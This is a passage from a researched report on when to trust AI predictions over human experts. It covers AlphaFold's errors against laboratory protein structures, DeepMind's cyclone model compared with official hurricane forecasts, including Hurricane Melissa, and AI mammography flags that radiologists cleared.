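| Two crystal forms of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% |

The last row is a baseline, since a protein's shape changes slightly from one kind of crystal to another. One in ten of AlphaFold's most confident residues was off by more than 2 ångströms, twice the rate of such differences between crystal forms. Errors also became more common as pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, fell. Terwilliger and colleagues note that DeepMind's own tests found pLDDT to be an unbiased estimate of local accuracy.

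The 10% figure is consistent with that calibration, because part of the error came from whole regions that were out of place. The predicted distance between atoms about 50 ångströms apart was typically off by 0.7 ångströms, compared with 0.1 for atoms close together. When the researchers smoothly bent each prediction toward the laboratory model, the average correlation with the map rose from 0.56 to 0.67, still well short of the laboratory models' 0.86. The remaining gap reflects local errors. In one enzyme, AlphaFold placed the backbone of six consecutive residues outside the density with very high confidence, while the laboratory model fitted the density closely.

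Side chains are especially important for drug design because drugs often bind to them. Excluding residues that AlphaFold predicted with low confidence or that touched neighboring molecules in the crystal, 20% of its side chains differed substantially from the laboratory model, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the experimental map. The corresponding figures for laboratory models of the same protein in two crystal forms were 6% and 2%. Errors were no rarer among the residues important enough for the laboratories to name in their papers, where AlphaFold got 53 of 733 (7%) clearly wrong.

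These proteins may not be typical, because the laboratories had solved their structures by a method that researchers tend to use on difficult ones. However, AlphaFold was unusually confident about them, giving 86% of their residues a score above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that some low-confidence regions, with scores below 70, are nearly correct and can often be recognized by their normal, tightly packed geometry.

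Experimental data quality explains most of the difference between these results and the register errors. Evolutionary evidence can help choose between registers when a blurry map leaves several possible, but AlphaFold's high confidence is a poor reason to move atoms that are clearly visible in a good map. A biologist deciding whether to defer to AlphaFold therefore needs to know the resolution at the disputed spot as well as the pLDDT.

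### Confident failures and newer versions

Some of AlphaFold's confident errors are much larger than 2 ångströms. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) review several in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*. The human protein BCCIP, which helps to repair DNA, comes in two forms, alpha and beta, whose sequences are about 80% identical. AlphaFold2 and its successor, AlphaFold3, predict the beta form correctly but give the alpha form the same shape. The laboratory structure of the alpha form, published in 2023, differs from the predicted one by more than 12 ångströms.

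Both versions of AlphaFold also confidently predict the wrong shape for pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune signaling protein. They give it the shape of the mature protein, which lacks the precursor's first 36 residues. In each case, a close relative with a different shape was probably in the training data.

Chakravarty and colleagues argue that AlphaFold largely matches new sequences to shapes it learned in training. Their best evidence concerns RfaH, a bacterial protein with a section that can switch from helices to a sheet. Sequences of related proteins point strongly to the sheet, but AlphaFold2 predicts the helices, which were probably in its training data. A similar program trained without such alternative shapes predicts the sheet from the same sequences.

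Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite evidence for a different view, that AlphaFold learned something about which shapes suit a sequence. When researchers gave it candidate shapes but no related sequences, its confidence scores ranked the resulting predictions by accuracy almost perfectly. Both views may be partly right. But if resemblance to a known protein raises AlphaFold's confidence, pLDDT will give little warning when a protein has a familiar sequence but an unfamiliar shape.

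AlphaFold3 predicts the wrong paired form of the human protein XCL1, while AlphaFold2 predicts the right one. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute AlphaFold2's success to memorized structures.

On ordinary proteins, the remaining errors are smaller. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (2025) reports that in the sixteenth contest, held in 2024, for each protein domain (a part of the chain that folds as a unit), at least one group predicted the fold correctly, and calls that problem nearly solved. Groups still had difficulty with irregular stretches, truncated sequences and shape changes caused by a partner protein. According to Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the large majority of methods in that contest, especially the successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. Agreement among them is therefore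 weaker evidence against a laboratory structure than agreement among independent methods would be. Modeling for the seventeenth contest ended in August 2026, and a conference is planned for December.

Newer systems also predict things that AlphaFold2 did not, such as how proteins bind small molecules. In February 2026, the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs announced a system that more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on a difficult test of this binding.

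Counting AlphaFold's failures depends on knowing which laboratory structures are right. *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures* (Williams, Gagnon and Sachleben, 2025) compared AlphaFold2's predictions with NMR structures for 3,085 proteins, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. A significant number scored below 0.5, which indicates a badly wrong prediction if the laboratory structure is correct. Pro-interleukin-18 scored 0.51. Aq1974, a bacterial protein with an unusual sequence, scored 0.59 at best. For Aq1974, AlphaFold2's own confidence measures did indicate that the prediction was unreliable.

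The researchers assumed every laboratory structure was correct. Most public records did not include the original peaks, so the researchers simulated them from the laboratory structures. A structure with the same kind of mistake as T1029 would match its simulated peaks well, and the researchers would count its disagreement with the prediction as AlphaFold2's error.

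## AI hurricane forecasts against the official forecast

A hurricane's actual track is known within days of a forecast, and the US National Hurricane Center scores every official forecast it issues. Hurricane forecasts can therefore be judged on a full record of successes and failures, which disputes over proteins and Go moves usually lack. The Center publishes a new official forecast every six hours for each storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Since 2025 its forecasters have also consulted AI models while preparing it, which complicates any comparison between the official forecast and the AI models.

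### How the forecasts are made and scored

A physics-based model, such as the American Global Forecast System (GFS), starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, based on satellite, aircraft and ground observations. It solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this until the end of the forecast. Software then finds the storm in the result. The calculation takes hours on a supercomputer.

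A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Learned models run in minutes or less, but they still depend on physics-based models, which help produce both the historical record used for training and the estimate of current conditions that each forecast starts from.

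A storm's path depends mainly on air currents hundreds of miles wide, which a coarse model can represent. Its strength depends on much smaller processes near its center. Google DeepMind's later cyclone model uses a grid with points 28 kilometers apart, a spacing greater than the width of a compact hurricane's eye. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), it also trained the model on the recorded positions and winds of nearly 5,000 storms, so the model predicts a storm's peak wind directly instead of taking it from the grid. The company's researchers do not fully understand why the model does so well at that resolution.

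The cyclone model also produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly because of random variation built into the network. In 2025 each ensemble had 50 members. Forecasters look at the average track and strength, called the ensemble mean, and at how many members show a particular outcome.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines the Center's measures. Lead time is how far in advance a forecast is made. Track error is the distance between the storm's forecast and actual positions, in nautical miles (one is about 1.15 ordinary miles). Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and actual maximum sustained wind, in knots, regardless of which is higher. The actual values come from the Center's analysis after the storm, which smooths out brief wobbles and can place the storm 5 to 10 miles from its observed center.

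The Center also converts errors into skill, the percentage improvement on a simple formula that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behavior:

skill = 100 × (*e*ᵦ − *e*) / *e*ᵦ

Here *e* is the forecast's error and *e*ᵦ is the formula's. For three-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, the formula's average error was 293.5 nautical miles and the official forecast's was 81.4, so the official forecast's skill was 72%. DeepMind's ensemble mean had an average error of 66.5 nautical miles and a skill of 77%.

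The Center releases its noon forecast at 3 p.m. Greenwich time, but the noon run of the GFS isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore shift the previous run to match the storm's current position and strength. The Center scores these shifted versions, so it compares its own forecast with guidance that its forecasters could have used.

### Hurricane Lee, 2023

GraphCast's best-known success was its forecast of Hurricane Lee in September 2023. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the model that November, a live version on the European weather centre's website predicted about nine days ahead that Lee would make landfall in Nova Scotia. Conventional forecasts varied more and settled on Nova Scotia only about six days ahead. Lee made landfall there on September 16.

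Lee's landfall matched GraphCast's prediction, but the prediction hardly contradicted the experts. GraphCast made it nine days ahead, and the Center's official track forecasts reach only five. The conventional models disagreed with one another, so they gave no firm alternative. Lee is also a single storm that the developer chose after the event. The developers' comparison over 2018 to 2021 is better evidence for GraphCast, because its median track error was lower than that of the European centre's physics-based model.

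### Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on October 21, 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 2* (2025) explains that the winds steering it were weak and that its path depended on its structure. If the storm organized into an upright column, it could turn northeast and cross Hispaniola, the island of Haiti and the Dominican Republic. If strong winds aloft kept it tilted, it would probably stall and then drift west.

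The GFS predicted the first path, but the official forecast favored the second because forecasters expected the disruptive winds to continue. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), they noted that most members of the GFS, European and DeepMind ensembles also kept the storm in the Caribbean. They put the official track between DeepMind's mean and a "corrected consensus", a weighted average of models that allows for their past errors. They expected winds of only 70 knots after five days.

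**October 22, 11 a.m.** DeepMind's mean now turned northeast, as the GFS did, and many members of its ensemble brought Melissa ashore on Hispaniola. Most other guidance, including the European centre's physics-based model, did not. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (2025), forecaster Philippe Papin slightly favored the slower path, but he placed his track just east of the European mean "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid" (GDMI is the Center's code for DeepMind's mean).

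The disagreement was material, and the official forecast was right. Papin's forecast position for the morning of October 25 was within about 12 nautical miles of where aircraft found the storm that day. The discussion gives no coordinates for DeepMind's mean, so its members' errors can only be estimated roughly. Melissa never reached Hispaniola and was still more than 100 nautical miles away on October 25, so any member that had brought it ashore there by then was off by at least that much.

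Papin's forecast of the storm's strength was less accurate. He kept it below the corrected consensus and the regional hurricane models, partly to avoid too sharp a change from the previous forecast. He predicted winds of 105 knots for the morning of October 27, but the actual speed was about 145 knots.

**October 23, 5 p.m.** DeepMind's mean track jumped from the northeast side of the model tracks to the southwest side, close to the European model. The official track moved only slightly. All 50 DeepMind members now predicted a major hurricane (winds of at least 96 knots), although Melissa was a ragged storm with 40-knot winds. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), Papin raised the official forecast for four days ahead to 125 knots. He noted that some regional hurricane models forecast even stronger winds, so DeepMind's model was not the only one predicting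 a major hurricane.

At 11 a.m. on October 24, the official track was roughly a blend of the corrected consensus and DeepMind's mean, according to the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025). It put the storm close to western Jamaica in four days. That forecast was off by only about 11 nautical miles, according to the *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025). The predicted wind of 130 knots was about 30 knots below the wind at landfall.

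As of 11 a.m. on October 25, about 40 of the 50 members of DeepMind's ensemble showed Melissa reaching Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, which starts at 137 knots. In the Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), Papin wrote that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty" and forecast a peak of 135 knots. The GFS track forecast was still too far east.

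**October 25, 5 p.m.** Six hours later, Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, which is Category 5. The Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) cites as reasons an eye that was beginning to appear, a rise in the estimated wind from 60 to 80 knots, and a regional hurricane model that also showed Category 5. By then the GFS, like the other models, showed the storm reaching Jamaica. Papin forecast that the storm would peak at sea and weaken slightly before landfall.

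Melissa came ashore in southwestern Jamaica on October 28 without weakening first. Its winds were 185 miles per hour (160 knots), according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025). The storm killed 45 people in Jamaica.

The storm's strength at landfall supported DeepMind's model over the 11 a.m. forecast, but the disagreement was small. The official forecast's peak was only 2 knots short of Category 5, and Papin had written that Category 5 remained possible. A single storm also can't show that 80% was the right probability. Papin's reason for holding back was debatable, because the ensemble members already followed somewhat different tracks and most of them still reached Category 5. However, a forecaster who always waited six hours for new observations before accepting a strong ensemble signal would avoid some false alarms and lose little when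 the signal was right.

In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart rates DeepMind's track forecasts over Melissa's whole life as equal to the official ones or slightly better. The official forecasts had lower intensity errors than every model up to four days ahead. The GFS performed very poorly, with an average five-day track error of about 500 miles, according to *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), a Local 10 article by Michael Lowry, the Miami television station's hurricane specialist.

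### The 2025 record

The Center's report gives these average track errors, in nautical miles, for the official forecast and the models over the same set of forecasts.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | DeepMind | GFS | Eastern Pacific: official | DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 26.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.1 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
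| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.5 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 78.2 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 119.0 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 159.1 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's at one to three days, a margin Cangialosi and colleagues call slight. Its advantage disappeared after three days. In the eastern Pacific, it had almost no advantage in the first day but was 27% better at four days.

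DeepMind did less well on intensity. The average errors, in knots, were as follows.

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | DeepMind | GFS | Eastern Pacific: official | DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
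| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 30.5 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 19.3 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 32.2 | 14.2 | 16.7 | 18.5 |

In the National Hurricane Center's final figures, DeepMind beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of the eight lead times scored (36, 48 and 60 hours) and tied it at 72 hours. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind beat it at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time.

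These averages rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to. The Atlantic comparison has 193 forecasts at 12 hours but only 59 at five days, and many are successive forecasts for the same storm, which tend to have similar errors. One storm can change the ranking of the models. Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% at lead times of four to seven days. The comparison also omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's output wasn't yet available.

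John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez helped write both the report and Google's paper on its cyclone model. The overlap matters little here, because the scoring formulas are fixed and the report's wording, if anything, understates the model's lead.

### Failures on intensity

Rapid intensification is an increase in a storm's winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It is especially dangerous just before landfall, and forecasters often fail to predict it. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025. The official forecast made large errors while Hurricane Humberto was strengthening, and in June it underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before striking southern Mexico. The comparison omits Erick and four other early Pacific storms, so DeepMind's record doesn't show whether the AI would have forecast Erick better.

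Local 10 reported that DeepMind's ensemble was the best tool in 2025 for predicting rapid intensification two or three days ahead, but that it performed poorly at shorter lead times. The Center scores such forecasts by dividing the number of correct predictions by the number of times that rapid intensification was predicted, occurred or both. The official forecast scored higher than all the models. False alarms lower the score, which partly avoids the bias of judging forecasts only after a disaster. However, the Center calculated it only for storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms about storms that never did.

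In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks better than the centre's physics-based model, but it had essentially no skill at predicting intensity. *Hurricane Melissa*, by Magnusson and Prates, reports that the AI ensemble "did not capture the intensification at all" for that storm. Some members of the physics-based ensemble did predict rapid strengthening, though not enough. Forecasts from both ensembles on October 20 to 22 also had the storm turning north too early.

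Lowry attributes the model's poor intensity forecasts largely to its training data. The historical weather record it learned from is too coarse to show how strong hurricanes were, and training to reduce the average error encourages cautious, weak predictions. DeepMind avoided this problem by adding recorded storm winds to its training data. Physics alone doesn't solve it, because the European centre's conventional physics-based global model also had little or no skill at forecasting intensity in the Atlantic.

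*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for this weakness. When applied retrospectively to the 2025 storms, it cut the European AI model's intensity error to about a third of its original size. It doesn't yet cover the centre's AI ensemble.

### The 2026 season so far

The 2026 season is a fairer test of DeepMind, because forecasters already knew it was the leading model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives results through September 6 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, compiled by James Franklin, a former chief of the Center's hurricane forecasters. DeepMind had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it roughly matched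 the official forecast, and the corrected consensus did best. These figures are preliminary and omit the European models.

Track error doesn't measure how consistent a forecast is from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than those of the official forecast. But its predicted path jumped about between runs, while the official forecast shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and timed it more consistently. Frequent jumps cause problems when officials have to decide whether to evacuate people, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency.

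*WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's newer model forecasts track and intensity slightly but consistently better than its predecessor. But the new ensemble's members are generally too close together on intensity and storm size, so real storms fall outside their range too often. A forecaster who counted members, as Papin did with Melissa, would therefore tend to be overconfident.

### When forecasters have already seen the AI forecast

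The official forecast is not a record of what forecasters would have predicted without AI. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster working alone would place the storm with an error *h*, DeepMind's error is *d*, and the official forecast gives DeepMind's position a weight *w* and her own the rest. Counting errors to the east as positive and to the west as negative, the official error is:

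*o* = *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

If a forecaster would predict *h* on her own, DeepMind's model predicts *d*, and she gives the model's prediction a weight of *w*, the official forecast differs from DeepMind's by (1 − *w*)(*h* − *d*). If she weights the two equally, half of the original disagreement disappears before anyone records it.

Suppose a forecaster working alone would have put the storm 80 miles too far east, and DeepMind's model puts it 40 miles too far west. If she averages the two, the official forecast is 20 miles too far east, which is more accurate than the model, even though her own forecast would have been less accurate. If the model's error were 40 miles to the east instead, the average would be 60 miles off. The model would still be more accurate, but by 20 miles instead of 40. The official record can therefore make unaided forecasters look better than they are, in the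 first case by enough to reverse the result.

Melissa's official tracks were blends of this kind on several days. Lowry argues that DeepMind protected the official forecast from the GFS's errors throughout the 2025 season. The official forecast normally gets worse when the GFS has a bad year, but in 2025 the official Atlantic track errors were below their five-year average even though the GFS's five-day errors were the highest in 20 years. His explanation is plausible but not established, because forecasters had other reasons to distrust the GFS, including a European model that was far more accurate at four and five days. On October 22, DeepMind's mean forecast the same wrong turn as the GFS, and following it alone would have made the official forecast worse.

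Forecasters generally had DeepMind's output and could have copied it, so the gap between the official errors and DeepMind's still shows whether their departures from it helped on average. The departures added about 15 nautical miles to the error for three-day Atlantic tracks in 2025, but reduced the error for three-day intensity in the eastern Pacific by 2.4 knots. This suggests deferring to DeepMind more on track than on intensity, though some of the added track error came from keeping forecasts consistent. The 2025 comparison relies partly on hindsight, because nobody knew in advance that DeepMind would be the best track model. DeepMind's lead in 2026 is stronger evidence, because its earlier record was public by then.

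Forecasters have to judge AI models mostly by their track record. They can examine the winds and pressures a physics-based model calculated to see why it turns a storm, but Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster". During Melissa, Papin justified relying on DeepMind by citing its accuracy that season, while he explained his doubts about the GFS by the storm's structure.

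The Center's staff differ in how they describe the result. Wallace Hogsett, its science operations officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast outperforms any individual model. That is true of the Center's three-year averages, which don't include DeepMind's model, but not of track forecasts in 2025.

To measure what forecasters add, they would need to write down a forecast before opening the AI output, then issue the official one as usual. The first forecast would show how accurate they are without AI, and comparing the two would show when seeing the output helped. The Center could not reasonably delay a warning for this while a hurricane approaches land, but it could run the test on the many storms that stay over open ocean.

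## Mammograms that AI flagged and radiologists cleared

When AI flags a mammogram that radiologists cleared, it can take years to learn which reading was right, because doctors do not biopsy a woman whose scan they read as clear. They learn that they missed a cancer only if it is found later. If the woman stays healthy, nothing draws attention to the disagreement.

### How screening works

Screening programs offer mammograms, which are breast X-rays, to women without symptoms. Dense breast tissue can hide a tumor in a 2D mammogram, which is a flat image. Digital breast tomosynthesis, or 3D mammography, reveals some of these tumors.

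Norway, like many European countries, uses double reading, which Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) describe in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. Two radiologists independently score each mammogram from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more images and perhaps a biopsy. Between 2017 and 2021, Norway's program recalled 3.3% of women and found cancer in 6.2 per 1,000. In a program covered by *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, for 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two readers had scored the mammogram as negative. American practices normally use a single reader.

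An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening examination and before the next one. Norway has 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations. Some of these tumors grow quickly after the scan, and others were already present but hidden or overlooked. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and still found nothing abnormal in 82 cases (69%).

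### Marks at the site of a later cancer

In 2025 Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues published a study of 224 women with interval cancers in the journal Radiology. Radiologists had read all the women's 3D mammograms as negative. The researchers ran a commercial program made by the company Lunit on the old scans, and it marked the cancer in 73 of them, or 32.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*. (RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, publishes the journal.)

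A detection counted as a success only if the program's mark was at the exact site of the later cancer. One of the 73 successes was the scan of a 41-year-old woman who found a lump in her left breast ten months after a negative reading. In the two views of that breast, the program had given suspicion scores of 81 and 75 out of 100 to an area of distorted tissue that matched the position of the tumor.

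Counting only the flags where the AI marked the right place makes a large difference. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports on 46 interval cancers. An AI program rated the earlier scans as intermediate or high risk in 27 of the 46 cases (59%), but it marked the right place in only 16 (35%). In the other 11 it marked something else, so the later cancer did not show that the mark was correct.

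A negative reading doesn't show whether the radiologist overlooked a spot or saw it and judged it harmless. In the same review, radiologists who knew where each cancer had appeared judged that 8 of the 46 had been plainly missed, 10 had shown a slight but significant sign, 9 had shown a vague sign, and 19 had shown nothing. People tend to see more in a scan once they know the answer, so these figures probably overstate what a careful reader could have caught at the time.

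Results were worse in women with earlier breast surgery or clips left from a biopsy. In this group, an AI tool located only 3 of 18 interval cancers, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. Newer software may not help much. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara, a widely used program. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. This may be because many interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier scan.

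These studies began with women who had cancer. Bahl's group also ran its software on 333 scans of women who had neither a recall nor a cancer diagnosis within a year, and it flagged 14% of them. Recalling every woman the software flagged would therefore mean recalling about one in seven healthy women.

### Four years of follow-up in the Netherlands

Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) began a much larger study, *AI as an independent second reader* in The Lancet Digital Health, with everyone who attended screening. They ran Transpara on 42,236 mammograms from 42,100 Dutch women and used the national cancer registry to see who developed cancer over the next four years. Of the 580 cancers, screening found 291, another 102 were interval cancers, and doctors diagnosed 187 later still.

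The AI recognized 61 of the 289 interval and later cancers, according to Allegretto in *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*. By the time of diagnosis, 57 of the 61 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 194 of the 291 cancers found at screening, so most of the 61 needed treatment. Suzanne van Winkel told Healthcare in Europe that when a later scan shows a tumor in a place radiologists had not recognized, "the AI was right earlier".

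A later cancer diagnosis vindicates the AI's flag if the tumor was already there when the mammogram was taken. But a cancer diagnosed four years later may not have existed then, so a longer delay makes the diagnosis weaker evidence that the AI was right.

A simulated program with one radiologist and the AI recalled any woman whom either flagged. It recalled 2,112 women, compared with 1,244 under double reading, and caught about 49 more of the 580 cancers, or one additional cancer for every 18 additional recalls. The comparison somewhat favors double reading, because its figures reflect consensus meetings that had dismissed many suspicions, and the simulation had no such meeting.

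### The denominator

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026), a prospective German study, gives the best count of disagreements in both directions. It enrolled 15,356 women between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and any that scored 10 went to a consensus meeting, where the radiologists could see the AI's marks. The radiologists referred 1,403 women to the meeting, and the AI added 861 whom both radiologists had cleared. The radiologists at the meeting recalled 149 of those 861, and 10 of the 149 had cancer.

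Subtracting the study's totals from one another gives the other combinations. The table scales them to 10,000 screened women.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled | Cancer found | No cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 561 | 97 | 6.5 | 554 |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | 678 | 270 | 8.5 | 669 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 236 | 179 | 60 | 176 |

When the AI alone objected, about one woman in 86 turned out to have cancer. When only the radiologists objected, the figure was one in 80. When both did, it was one in four. Neither party's lone suspicion was worth much, mainly because cancer is rare in a screening program. (One of the 13 cancers in the middle row belongs to a woman whom the AI did flag, but for a spot in the wrong breast.)

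All nine invasive cancers that only the AI caught had features of a slower-growing, hormone-sensitive type, while four of the 13 that it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that does not respond to hormone treatment.

The 6.5 figure is a minimum because the researchers did not follow every woman the AI flagged. Radiologists at the meeting dismissed 712 of the AI's 861 contested flags after reviewing the same mammograms again, and the researchers did not check which of those women later developed cancer.

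A University of California, Los Angeles, study of about 31,500 examinations followed women for a year. Its radiologists worked without AI. On the 26,693 2D examinations, they recalled 7.2% of women and caught 88.6% of the cancers, while the AI system Transpara rated 14.0% as elevated risk and caught 74.4%, according to *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Hall (2025) reports in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that 3,625 of the AI's flags were false. Together, these figures imply about 150 cancers, of which the radiologists missed about 17.

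These totals don't include the number of women the AI flagged and the radiologists cleared, but it must be at least 680 per 10,000, even if the AI flagged every woman the radiologists recalled. The radiologists missed about 6 cancers per 10,000. Even if the AI caught all of them, at most 1% of the contested flags were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, which agrees with the German figure.

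The share of these women who develop cancer is slightly higher with longer follow-up. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance*, reports on 82,899 Korean women followed for a median of 5.3 years. Those whom the AI flagged and radiologists cleared had 2.3 times the cancer risk of women whom both cleared. Among women with dense breasts, who made up 87% of the group, just over 19 per 1,000 of those whom the AI flagged and radiologists cleared developed cancer within five years. These women were 43 on average, so the figure may differ in older populations.

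AI often wrongly flags calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Martiniussen and colleagues examined 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI programs had both rated among the most suspicious 5%, although two radiologists had cleared them and the women remained free of cancer for six years. In about 70%, the AI had marked calcifications. The reviewers called 93% of the scans normal when they could compare them with the woman's earlier mammograms, but only 58% when they couldn't. A deposit that has not changed in years is probably harmless, so a radiologist who sees the same deposit on an earlier scan has good reason to override a program that analyzes only the latest one. In a study of 3D mammograms, benign calcifications also made up 40% of the findings that only the AI wrongly flagged (Hall, 2025, *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives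 with AI*).

### Checking the AI's flags at once

Doctors can avoid the long wait by giving flagged women another examination. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a service in which a radiologist reviewed scans that the AI flagged after double reading had not led to a recall. Per 10,000 women, this took 700 to 1,100 extra readings and led to 16 to 30 extra recalls, which found 7 to 16 more cancers. Depending on the phase of the rollout, 0 to 23 of those recalls were unnecessary. The German meeting recalled many more women for about the same number of cancers, so the number of extra recalls depends largely on how carefully people filter the AI's flags.

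*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI. The trial used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can detect tumors that dense tissue hides on a mammogram. The researchers applied their own AI tool to the mammograms of 59,354 women and invited to the trial those whose mammogram was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%. About a third accepted, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to receive an MRI.

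Doctors found 36 cancers among the 559 women who had the scan, a rate of 64 per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 47 to 88). Surgeons operated on 35 of the women and found invasive cancer in 30, with a median tumor size of 13 millimeters. An earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans.

One in 16 is far more than the one in 86 in Germany, and the method of checking probably explains much of the gap. The two figures also measure different things. The Swedish tool combines three models, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, how easily her tissue could hide a tumor, and how suspicious the image looks. A high score can therefore mean that the mammogram is unreliable, without implying that the radiologists overlooked something. The women in the trial also chose to take part. Those with low scores had no MRI scans, so the trial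 cannot show how many cancers the scans would have found in that group.

MRI may also find tumors that would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome addresses this by comparing the number of advanced cancers over 27 months in women who were and were not assigned to MRI. The 2024 report covers only the cancers the scans detected.

### MASAI and an American study without a gain

The strongest evidence that AI helps a whole screening program comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's marks, so the trial tests radiologists using AI rather than the AI's disagreements with them.

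*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarizes the earlier results. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026), reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

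The trial required the AI group to have at most 20% more interval cancers than the control group. The AI group met this requirement because the ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, entirely below the limit of 1.20. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

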